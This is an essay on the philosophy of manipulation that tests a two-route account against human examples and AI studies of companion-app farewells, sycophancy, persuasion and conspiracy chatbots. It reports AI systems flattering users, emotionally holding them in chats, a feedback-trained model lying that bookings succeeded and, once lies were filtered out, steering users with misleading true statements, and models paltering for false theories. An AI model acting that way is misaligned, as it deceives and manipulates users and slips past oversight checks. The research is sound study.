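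To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or with one of five replies taken from the apps, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the ordinary goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie said it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four replies led to averages of between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

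Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies, since some people stayed to tell the chatbot off. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any of the replies, though people probably wouldn't feel much guilt after chatting for only fifteen minutes. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About 43% of these people answered politely, and three quarters said again that they were leaving. After Jessie described grabbing one person by the arm, that person suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

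The traits involved here were mostly curiosity, which nearly everyone has, and politeness, which is a good trait. Neither is a weakness in ordinary life, so if they count at all, they are contextual weaknesses. The "one more thing" reply creates the context itself, because nobody wonders about the extra thing until the chatbot mentions it. The reply doesn't seem to need an emotional bond to work. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated that part of the experiment with 1,160 people, it was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

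It is less clear that these people gave in to a weakness. The experimenters had told them to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave, and staying an extra minute or so to hear what someone has to say is at most a small lapse. A user who stays late every night would be a better example of weakness, but the study didn't follow anyone for that long.

Some of the replies contained falsehoods. "I exist solely for you" is false of a commercial app, but it misleads users about the relationship only if they believe it, and one participant cheerfully told Jessie "you're going to stop existing lol". The reply that held people longest contained nothing plainly false. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies without chatting first. They rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined than the neutral goodbye did to give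 up the app or warn others about it.

### Flattery from eleven models

Flattery usually plays on vanity or insecurity, which some people have much more of than others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that flattery from chatbots affects people much more generally. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them excessively. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The tests were run between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to the preprint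 of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so newer models may behave differently.

Three experiments with 2,405 people measured the effects. In two, people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those with the disapproving one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. The differences were larger for the imagined disputes. People also thought the approving replies were better and said they were more likely to use the same chatbot again.

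These effects remained after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone" can be susceptible. If so, the weakness is a bias nearly everyone shares toward believing they were right. We can call a universal tendency a weakness only by comparison with how people ought to judge, not by comparing one person with others, as we do when we call someone vain. A rule that protected only vulnerable groups would leave out most of the people in these experiments.

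It is harder to say whether flattery made people judge worse. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues explain in the preprint that, in the live conversations, they told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Some of the 800 people had presumably behaved quite well, and for them the disapproving chatbot was the misleading one. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm to judgment, because the forum had found the author at fault in each of them.

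A sentence like "You did what's right for you" is also hard to classify as true or false. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute, and that omission can mislead people without any false statement. Participants' beliefs about the adviser were more clearly false, since they often described the flattering chatbots as objective, fair or honest. When Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity in one experiment, flattery had a bigger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so deception may explain part of the effect. Telling people that an AI had written the reply didn't reduce its influence on them.

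### Models that singled out susceptible users

Earlier research had raised the opposite worry, that a model might learn to exploit a few people and treat everyone else well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them in things like drug use or theft. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Training on user feedback also made Google's Gemma-2 models behave much worse.

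The weakness in this experiment was a lasting trait. Background descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. The model still learned to target the susceptible users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. But no real people took part, and the researchers had set up the susceptible users to reward harmful advice. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can teach a model, but not how many real people would reward such advice.

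In the therapy conversations, the trained model stopped discussing the bad consequences of what users wanted to do. In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to lie that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users didn't have to be gullible to believe the lie, since they had no way to check it. If that is a weakness, it is one of position rather than character, as with the admitting officer in Rudinow's story.

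Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying about bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking at all. It could do this without saying anything false, for example by asking about the weather, so someone checking only for false statements would have concluded that the filter had worked.

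## When the target ends up believing something true

If the weather in New York really was bad, a user who gave up the trip because the booking chatbot asked about the weather may have had no false beliefs, so the case is hard to classify as deception. In cases like this, a defender of the account has to find a false belief about something else, find a weakness that was exploited, or accept that there was no manipulation.

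### False beliefs from true statements

In the easiest case, the statement is true but the belief it produces is false. In the draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin imagines that David and Jack are both interested in Susan. Jack is Catholic and prefers to date other Catholics. David knows that Susan is Catholic, but he recently saw her going into a synagogue to talk to the rabbi about a charity fundraiser. He mentions to Jack that he saw her there, hoping Jack will decide that she is Jewish and lose interest.

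If Jack does, he has a false belief that David meant him to have, so this is manipulation by deception. David's remark is true but misleading, like Mary's remark about Valentino's mononucleosis. Jack hasn't reasoned badly. Gorin points to expectations that the philosopher Paul Grice described, such as that people will stick to what is relevant and won't say less than they need to. David's remark misleads Jack because Jack assumes David is meeting them. A rule against false statements wouldn't cover this, though Anthropic's rules for its Claude models also cover true statements that create false impressions.

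People can also mislead by selective emphasis, stressing the facts that favor a conclusion and leaving out those that count against it. In another of Gorin's examples, a researcher is recruiting terminally ill patients for a drug trial. He tells them truthfully that the new drug often has serious side effects, but that in an earlier study it extended life for twice as long as the standard drug. He doesn't tell them that this means two months instead of one, and many people would rather have one fairly comfortable month than two bad ones.

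It is harder to say what these patients falsely believe. Some may imagine an extra year, and the researcher has deceived those patients. Others may have no figure in mind, which makes them ignorant rather than mistaken. Cohen distinguishes keeping people ignorant from deceiving them, but cites an exception from the philosopher Thomas Carson. Withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. A medical researcher has such an obligation, so he has also deceived the patients with no figure in mind.

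Politicians often rely on true or uncheckable statements, and Gorin's best-known political case is a good test of whether the resulting belief is false. Jones is running for president of the United States and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly invokes Scripture when arguing for his platform, although he is very skeptical that God exists. He is counting on voters to infer that he is "like them" and to treat that as a reason to vote for him. Gorin uses the case to show that a manipulator can work through people's reasoning without bypassing it.

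Whether the voters' belief is true depends on what they take "like them" to mean. If they conclude that Jones shares their faith, they are wrong, and he has deceived them even if he only quoted the Bible and never said he believed it. If they conclude only that he will govern as they want, and he does intend to carry out his platform, they are right. Many voters presumably conclude both, and trust him on policy partly because they think his faith will hold him to his platform. The two-route account covers these voters, but not a voter who wrongly thinks Jones is devout and cares only about his tax plan, because her mistake didn't affect her vote.

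### Mistakes about the speaker

The philosopher Daniel Sokol raised a stranger case, in which someone says something false, expects the hearer to disbelieve it, and so leads the hearer to the truth. Suppose you want a colleague to find a document that you can't openly hand over, and he is sure that you always lie to him. You tell him there is nothing in the left-hand drawer, so he opens it and finds the document.

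Your colleague now has a true belief about the drawer, which he reached by rejecting the one false thing you said. But he falsely believes you were trying to keep the document from him, and he opened the drawer because of that belief. You have therefore deceived him about your intentions, so the deceptive route applies.

A liar can also lead someone to the truth by accident. In a variant of the story of Bill's bike, Bill thinks the brakes are worn out, but his brother has replaced them without telling him. Bill tells Anne the bike is in perfect shape, expecting to cheat her, but his claim is true. Sartre's prisoner made the same kind of mistake when he sent the guards to the cemetery where his comrade happened to be.

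Anne's belief about the bike is true, but she wrongly believes that Bill is being honest with her. Rudinow's first definition covers Bill because it defines an attempt to manipulate, and Bill attempted to deceive her. Whether he succeeded matters more for Anne's consent than for Bill's blame. Mandava and Millum hold that deception about the relevant facts invalidates consent. Anne agreed to pay a hundred dollars for a bike in perfect shape and got one, so her consent to the sale looks sound, but Bill deserves as much blame as he would if the brakes had failed.

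Looking for a false belief about the speaker works well in both of these cases, but if we did it everywhere, we would count too much influence as deceptive. Nearly everyone who influences people keeps some intentions private, and Bělohrad's claim that all manipulation is deceptive rests on that. Cohen replies that a buyer who doesn't tell a vendor why she wants something isn't manipulating him, and that a general duty to reveal our intentions would violate our privacy. Gorin suggests a narrower duty not to hide intentions that are relevant to the other person's intentions or interests. Even that covers a lot, since a shopkeeper's wish to get rid of old stock is relevant to his customers. It seems better to also require that the target acts on the mistake, which your colleague did and the voter interested only in taxes did not.

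### True conclusions from invented evidence

Suppose Leo tells his brother about a made-up study of ten thousand smokers to get him to stop smoking. His brother correctly concludes that smoking is likely to shorten his life, but he also falsely believes that the study exists. The deceptive route applies, because the two-route account doesn't require the false belief to be the conclusion. Renzo would reach the same verdict, since Leo's brother does the right thing for the wrong reason. His true belief is also less secure than it looks, because if he finds out that there was no study, he may decide that the danger was invented too.

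In a more sympathetic example from Gorin, Mildred has dementia and an infection that needs treatment, but her son Nathaniel can't persuade her to go to the hospital. She sometimes mistakes him for her late husband. The next time she does, Nathaniel plays along and tells her to have the infection treated, and she agrees. She is right that she should go, but she falsely believes that her husband is the one telling her. Her dementia is also clearly a weakness, so Nathaniel both deceives her and exploits a weakness, although many people would think he did the right thing.

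### Ninety percent survive

Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to have an operation and tells her that 90% of people survive it. The surgeon chose the survival rate over the death rate for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear the survival rate. The patient correctly believes that 90% survive, and she can easily work out that 10% die. Unless she also assumes the surgeon is neutral and relies on that, she has no false belief, so the case must either count as exploitation of weakness or fit neither category.

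Some people defend such framing on the grounds that doctors have to give one figure or the other, or at least give one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The comparison seems right as far as it goes. A surgeon who gives survival rates out of habit is like a passenger who jostles people by accident, but the question is about a surgeon who chooses the figure to sway the patient.

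The only weakness to exploit here is the tendency to be swayed by wording, which nearly everyone has. If we count that tendency as a weakness, it is hard to exclude similar habits, such as giving too much weight to vivid stories or to whatever one heard most recently. Most persuasion benefits from some such habit, including honest persuasion by a doctor who describes one patient's death to make a risk feel real. If every such habit is a weakness, then "playing on a weakness" just means "benefiting from any bad reasoning", and the two-route account becomes very close to Noggle's view that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes.

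The patient may not even have reasoned badly. If she would accept the operation after hearing the survival rate and refuse it after hearing the death rate, her choice depends on the wording, but that doesn't show which choice would be the mistake. Ms. Jackson, who was ninety, had always wanted every treatment available, so we can tell that she made a mistake when her doctor put her off one by telling her that 10% die. But many patients have no such settled view. The surgeon's choice of figure may also be informative. If surgeons tend to cite survival rates when they recommend an operation, a patient who responds to this is treating it as advice, and taking a surgeon's advice is usually sensible.

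### An advocate who would have argued the other side

The surgeon at least relies on a known quirk of human judgment. Suppose instead that a construction company pays Nadia to persuade a town to build a bypass. She tells the residents that it will halve the traffic past the school and cost less than widening the old road. Both claims are true and relevant, and she makes them calmly. The residents come to believe that the bypass is a good idea, and they are right. If the bypass's opponents had hired her, she would have talked about the farmland and the noise, just as truthfully and probably with as much success.

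If the residents take Nadia for an independent expert, she has deceived them about herself. But if she begins by saying who pays her, they have no false belief about the bypass or about her. They don't know what she has left out, but they have good reason to suspect that she has left something out. She isn't exploiting a weakness either, unless being unable to weigh facts you haven't been told counts as a weakness. On the two-route account, then, she isn't manipulating anyone.

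Gorin would probably disagree, judging by the example of a presidential candidate called Green. Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, but knows she can't win on that issue. She asks polling experts what voters want and adopts the most popular position on everything else, whether or not she agrees with it. She then argues for these positions persuasively. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are the right ones, so people who vote for her platform have good reason to. Once in office, she pushes through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks Green manipulated them, because she chose her platform only for its popularity.

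This does seem manipulative, but much of that impression may come from what Green hides. Her voters presumably thought she cared about the policies she argued for, and might have voted differently if they knew what she cared about most. If she had announced that her platform came from the polls and that her real interest was the climate, we would be more likely to call her an opportunist than a manipulator. Nadia's case is a cleaner test because she has already said what she is doing.

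### Four ways to repair the account

One response is to widen deception to cover omission. On this view, Nadia deceived the residents by leaving out the farmland. But everybody leaves things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that even nutrition labels could be manipulative, because they may lead people to choose food for their health rather than for its taste, yet nobody would say that a label deceives shoppers by not mentioning taste. Carson's exception sets a more sensible limit, because it counts omission as deception only when the speaker owes people the information. Nadia's speech would then be deceptive if the town's own planning officer gave it, but not when Nadia does. This still doesn't cover the surgeon, because the patient could work out anything the surgeon omitted by subtracting from a hundred.

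Widening the definition of weakness works better for the surgeon's case, provided that we don't widen it to all bad reasoning. We could count a bias as a weakness only when the influencer chooses a wording because the target would decide differently if they heard the same information in another form. This definition covers the surgeon and Ms. Jackson's doctor, but not the doctor who describes a patient's death, because the story adds something that the bare figure doesn't contain. The boundary isn't perfectly clear, since even a choice between equivalent figures can hint at what the speaker recommends. The definition also doesn't cover Nadia, and any definition of weakness that did would count nearly everyone who knows more than their audience as a manipulator.

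We could also add a third route for influence that doesn't track reasons. Gorin's draft describes several ways this can happen. Some manipulators know that the target has no good reason to do what they want. Others, like Nadia, know that there is a good reason but don't care. A paternalistic manipulator, such as a surgeon who sincerely thinks the operation is best, cares about the reason but chooses a method only because it works. The third route would cover both of the difficult cases, but it would also cover Bill's lie and most guilt trips. That would make the two original routes unnecessary, so we would be replacing Rudinow's account rather than repairing it.

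The third route would also make the verdict depend on the speaker's motives. Suppose Nadia's colleague Tom gives the same speech word for word, but believes in the bypass and would stop campaigning if he found a serious mistake in his figures. On this view, Nadia manipulates the residents and Tom doesn't, though the residents hear the same facts from both and have the same grounds for believing them. That may be right for judging Nadia, but it is less useful for deciding whether the residents need protection.

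Finally, a defender can deny that these are cases of manipulation. This is easy to accept for Nadia, as long as she says who pays her. People who listen to lawyers and campaigners expect someone else to speak for the other side. It is harder to accept for the surgeon, because his patient came for help with a decision, and she would probably object if she learned why he had chosen that figure. Even if he didn't manipulate her, we could still say that he failed in his duty to help her decide.

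No single response suits both cases, and one may not need to. The most plausible combination is to accept that an open advocate like Nadia isn't manipulating anyone, apply the narrow definition of weakness to the surgeon, and count omissions as deception when the speaker owes people the information. This keeps both routes to manipulation, but to apply them we must first decide what a surgeon or a planning officer owes the people who rely on them.

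### Would it have worked if the claim were false?

A quicker test may be to ask whether the influence would have worked as well if the claim were false. In an example from Gorin's draft, Carlos has had a worrying performance review, so he tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganization of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes this, but he would have said the same if he had thought the reorganization was incompetent, because he only wants her to like him. Gorin contrasts him with an honest persuader, who typically stops when she notices that her own argument is unsound, even if the listener hasn't noticed.

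The example combines two questions that can have different answers. One is whether the speaker would still have made the claim if it were false, and the other is whether the false claim would still have worked. Suppose a stranger asks you the way to the station and you tell her correctly. She would have believed false directions just as readily, but you would never have given them, and you haven't manipulated her. People often can't check what others tell them, so asking whether a false claim would have worked makes nearly all honest testimony look suspicious.

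The result of the test also depends on which claim we apply it to. It raises no doubt about Nadia when we apply it to her claim that the bypass will halve the traffic past the school, because a resident could look up the forecast and catch her if she were wrong. It does raise a doubt about her when we apply it to her conclusion that the town should build the bypass, because she would have found other true facts to support that conclusion even if it were false.

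Some manipulation passes the test. The surgeon's statement would persuade very few people if only 40% of patients survived the operation, so its effect depends heavily on the facts. Yet putting it in terms of survival makes it more persuasive whatever the figure is. The test doesn't help with emotional blackmail either. Irving's threat to end the friendship might work just as well if he were bluffing, but it is manipulative even if he means it.

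The most useful version of this question is whether the same speaker would have made an equally effective case for the opposite conclusion. We can seldom find this out about a person, but researchers can tell a chatbot to argue the other side and measure how effective its case is.

### Chatbots on both sides of a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

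Three of the four experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. One used a version from which researchers had removed nearly all safeguards, another used the standard version, and the third used the standard version instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| GPT-4o version | Participants | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
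|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot moved people about as far toward the theories as away from them, so it was about as persuasive when its conclusion was false. In the first experiment, people rated its arguments as somewhat stronger when it was promoting a theory (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale). True conclusions did produce more large shifts, with 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

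The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two thirds and left the effect of arguing against one about the same. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the chatbot didn't argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. But where it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The chatbot can stress a suggestive fact, leave out the context, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply something false. David misled Jack in the same way, but the chatbot has many more facts to choose from.

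Most of what the chatbot said in favor of the theories was accurate even without the instruction. In the standard version, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, which was almost exactly the average rise. Someone who checked those conversations claim by claim would have found little wrong, although nearly all of the conclusions were false.

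The conversations that argued against the theories are more like Leo's talk with his brother. Their conclusion was nearly always true, but about one claim in eight was false when the safeguards were removed. Some people therefore probably gave up a false theory partly because of invented evidence. Where the theory was true, a chatbot allowed to lie in support of it may have led people to the truth, much as Bill did with Anne.

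In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four then-leading models, which were explicitly allowed to invent evidence. When promoting the theories, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. The share of false claims was 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini, so the models that made more false claims weren't more persuasive, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore train a chatbot to be more or less willing to argue for the opposite conclusion.

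After each conversation that promoted a theory, participants learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. The result is encouraging for correcting lies but less so for correcting misleading truths, because each statement is accurate and a fact-checker can correct only the overall impression.

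### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are a special case, since people may know little about them and have nothing to lose by being wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

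People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude pushed the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it pushed the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it pushed the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 points when it pushed the wrong one. In all three cases, pushing the wrong answer changed accuracy at least as much as pushing the right one.

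When Claude argued for a right answer, it was in Nadia's position, because it would have argued for the wrong one if chance had gone the other way. If it supported a right answer with made-up facts, it was in Leo's position.

But the quiz takers learned to resist Claude's wrong answers as they went along. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. Quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident of the correct answer after Claude had argued for the wrong one followed Claude less often afterward, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. So whether a false claim would have worked as well depends partly on how often people have dealt with the speaker. Someone who has a single conversation about a conspiracy theory gets no such chance to learn that the speaker is misleading them.

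### Political facts, true and false

Political opinions are harder to fit into the series, because there is often no agreement on whether the target ended up believing something true. Researchers can still check the claims a chatbot makes during the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 claims from conversations between 19 language models and 76,977 adults in the UK. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The positions were politically balanced overall, so these models, too, would have argued the other side if assigned it.

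The models persuaded people mainly with information. Those told to present facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group, while those told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted it by 8.3. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those given the basic instruction, though one might expect moral appeals to offer more ways to work on people's emotions. Giving the models personal information about the people they were talking to added less than half a point on average. Rudinow's manipulator, by contrast, relies on privileged insight into the target's personality.

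About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but the more persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate ones. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that additional false ones helped persuade people.

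These conversations combine several of the cases. Many people were left with false beliefs about particular facts, which is deceptive if someone intended it, though the false claims may have been a by-product of asking for so many. The accurate claims resemble Nadia's. A weakness may also be involved, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and nobody can check 25 claims in that time. We can't tell from the number of claims alone whether a long list of facts persuades people because the facts are good, which is ordinary argument, or because people can't examine it, in which case it works somewhat like the flood of detail in an overlong consent form.

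In Nadia's case, a good deal depended on whether she said whose side she was on. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied elections in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. Participants talked to a chatbot that advocated for one of the top two candidates. It changed their preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do, even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They were in much the same position as residents who know that Nadia works for the construction company.

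But Nadia's facts were all true. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that such models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Voters who know that a chatbot is on one candidate's side can suspect that it may be leaving things out, but they can't tell from this which of its claims are wrong.

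## Whether an AI system without clear intentions can manipulate

A human canvasser who gives a voter a wrong figure has either lied or made a mistake. The two-route account relies on this distinction, but it isn't clear that it applies to a chatbot. Rudinow's definition requires someone to be trying to mislead the target or to suppose that the target has a weakness. A system can influence people effectively without anyone, human or machine, obviously doing either.

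### Tactics that nobody chose

Automated A/B testing is the simplest case. A website shows visitors different versions of a page and records which version gets more of them to buy something. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, cites an account of software that runs such tests and then installs the winning version by itself. That version may be a dark pattern, such as a page that makes a service so tiring to cancel that people give up, even though whoever switched the software on may have wanted only more sales.

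Suppose a hotel-booking site has a language model write hundreds of short notices, and a testing tool keeps whichever ones raise bookings. One of these, "Only one room left!", appears on many pages where it is false. Another, "Don't let your kids down this summer", raises bookings among parents. A third truthfully mentions that the beach is two minutes away. The site's owner asked for more bookings and hasn't read any of the notices.

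If a sales manager had picked the notice about rooms to mislead guests, and the one about kids to play on parents' guilt, these would be clear examples of deception and exploitation of weakness. But the testing tool only compares booking figures and has no beliefs about rooms or parents. Noggle's 1996 account has the same difficulty, because it relies on the influencer's own standards, and the tool has no view on how guilty parents should feel.

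Recommender systems and chatbots can learn tactics in much the same way. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a recommender that is rewarded when people keep watching. It might steer them into a long video series, because people who have already watched several episodes feel they should finish. Chatbots can learn from users' ratings, as the model that lied about bookings did. They also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation to imitate.

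### Judging by effects

The quickest solution is to ignore intention and judge a system by its effects on people. Sven Nyholm, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, attributes a view like this to Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey. On this view, a technology that gives people false ideas has deceived them, whether or not it can intend to.

Defining manipulation by its effects alone includes too much, though. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson give a counterexample in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a summary of a paper they published in 2022. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has changed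 his desires without engaging his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

They contrast this with an imaginary engineer at Instagram, who builds an algorithm to show people videos and ads that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows American users far-right videos calling for insurrection, alongside ads for guns, an outcome the engineer did not expect. Some users like the videos, and others are repelled but can't look away.

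Pepp and colleagues think the algorithm manipulates people. They count an influence as manipulation if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and this tendency is part of the reason it exists. The algorithm shows the videos partly because these keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to, whereas the effect on Daniel is no part of why the stranger looks that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites their 2022 paper for the view that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, but in the paper's summary Pepp and colleagues insist that talk of machines manipulating people needn't be metaphorical.

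Their account works well for the hotel site. The tool keeps the notice about rooms because it raises bookings, but the notice does that only by misleading people, so misleading them is part of why the tool keeps it. If guests had known how many rooms were free, the notice would have lost the test. The notice about the beach, by contrast, won because it told guests something true that they cared about.

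Other cases are harder for the account. A baby's cry is very hard to ignore, and it presumably evolved because parents respond to it before they have thought about it. It seems to meet both conditions, yet few people would say that newborns manipulate their parents. A defender could reply that the cry helps parents' reasoning, since the baby usually does need something. Imitation raises the opposite problem, that the account may cover too little. A model that has only learned to predict text may guilt-trip a user because people in its training data guilt-trip each other. The effect on users played no part in the model's training, so the account covers this case only if we trace the explanation back to the people who wrote the text.

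Part of finding out why a system produces an output is examining its training. Carroll and colleagues gave an early account of AI manipulation with four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can diagram what affects what and look for a path from the system's outputs through the user's beliefs or preferences to the reward. The hotel's tool has such a path, since notices change guests' beliefs, which affect bookings. But the true notice about the beach lies on the same path, so the diagram shows that changing guests' beliefs can raise the reward, not that misleading them does. A system may also never learn to act on an incentive it has.

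### Requiring intention

One can also keep the intention requirement and conclude that machines don't manipulate anyone. Nyholm compares this to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. He is skeptical of the strictest version, but thinks it makes sense to say that manipulativeness is a moral vice and that no current technology is the kind of agent that can have vices.

This keeps the blame on people, but it is hard to accept from the target's side. Klenk imagines that Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with Othello's state of mind still seems wrong. Klenk therefore gives a separate account of being manipulated, on which a person's behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello had suspected Desdemona because of a bad dream, he would have been just as mistaken, but nobody would have manipulated him. And if she really had been unfaithful,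 he could still complain about how Iago led him to believe it.

The difficulty is in the words "in the right way". Suppose a woman stays in every evening because someone mugged her. An injustice explains her behavior, and she wouldn't stay in without it, but the mugger hasn't manipulated her into staying in. Klenk grants that the account needs a fuller theory of which explanations count. Until it has one, we can use it to ask whether the hotel site wronged its guests, which is a good question, but a yes wouldn't show that the site manipulated them, since many wrongs aren't manipulation.

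The conclusion that machines don't manipulate also assumes that they have no intentions. That assumption is safe enough for a testing tool. But in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) expects that whether more advanced systems have mental states will remain controversial for some time, even as they improve.

Carroll and colleagues use a less demanding notion of intent, meant to avoid this controversy. Under their definition, a system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. Henry Ashton draws on criminal law and tries to make intent testable with four conditions: the system has alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it.

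The hotel's tool chooses among notices and observes bookings. After enough trials it can estimate how many bookings each notice will bring, which is a kind of foresight, and it scores notices by their bookings. So it arguably intends the bookings. But it can't observe whether guests believe there is only one room left, so by Ashton's conditions it doesn't intend them to believe it. This is a problem for the two-route account, which requires an intention or a supposition about the means, because here we can find only an intention about the end.

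Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game can form an internal model of the board. A chatbot might likewise have an internal model of what its user believes. If researchers found one and showed that the chatbot used it to choose a misleading reply, they could reasonably argue that the deception was intended.

Behavior can also be evidence of intent. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system has something like intent if it adapts to maintain its influence when circumstances change. The booking chatbot did something similar across training runs. When filtering its training data stopped the lies, it steered users away from booking instead. This suggests that lying was only one way of getting good ratings. A con artist also lies only as a means to something else, but he knows that he is lying. The chatbot's change of tactics doesn't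 show whether it had anything like that knowledge.

### Manipulation-like influence and teams

Nyholm prefers two compromises. One is that technologies can influence people in "manipulation-like" ways. Just as a robot can reproduce the facial expressions of an emotion without feeling anything, it can reproduce some of what human manipulators do. Nyholm takes the list of what they do from Allen Wood's summary of Marcia Baron's work: deception, pressure, and playing on emotions, needs or weaknesses of character. This is very close to the list Rudinow started with.

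This is hard to object to, partly because it settles so little. Anyone with a rule against manipulation still has to decide whether the rule covers influence that only resembles manipulation. If the rule is meant to protect the target, it probably should.

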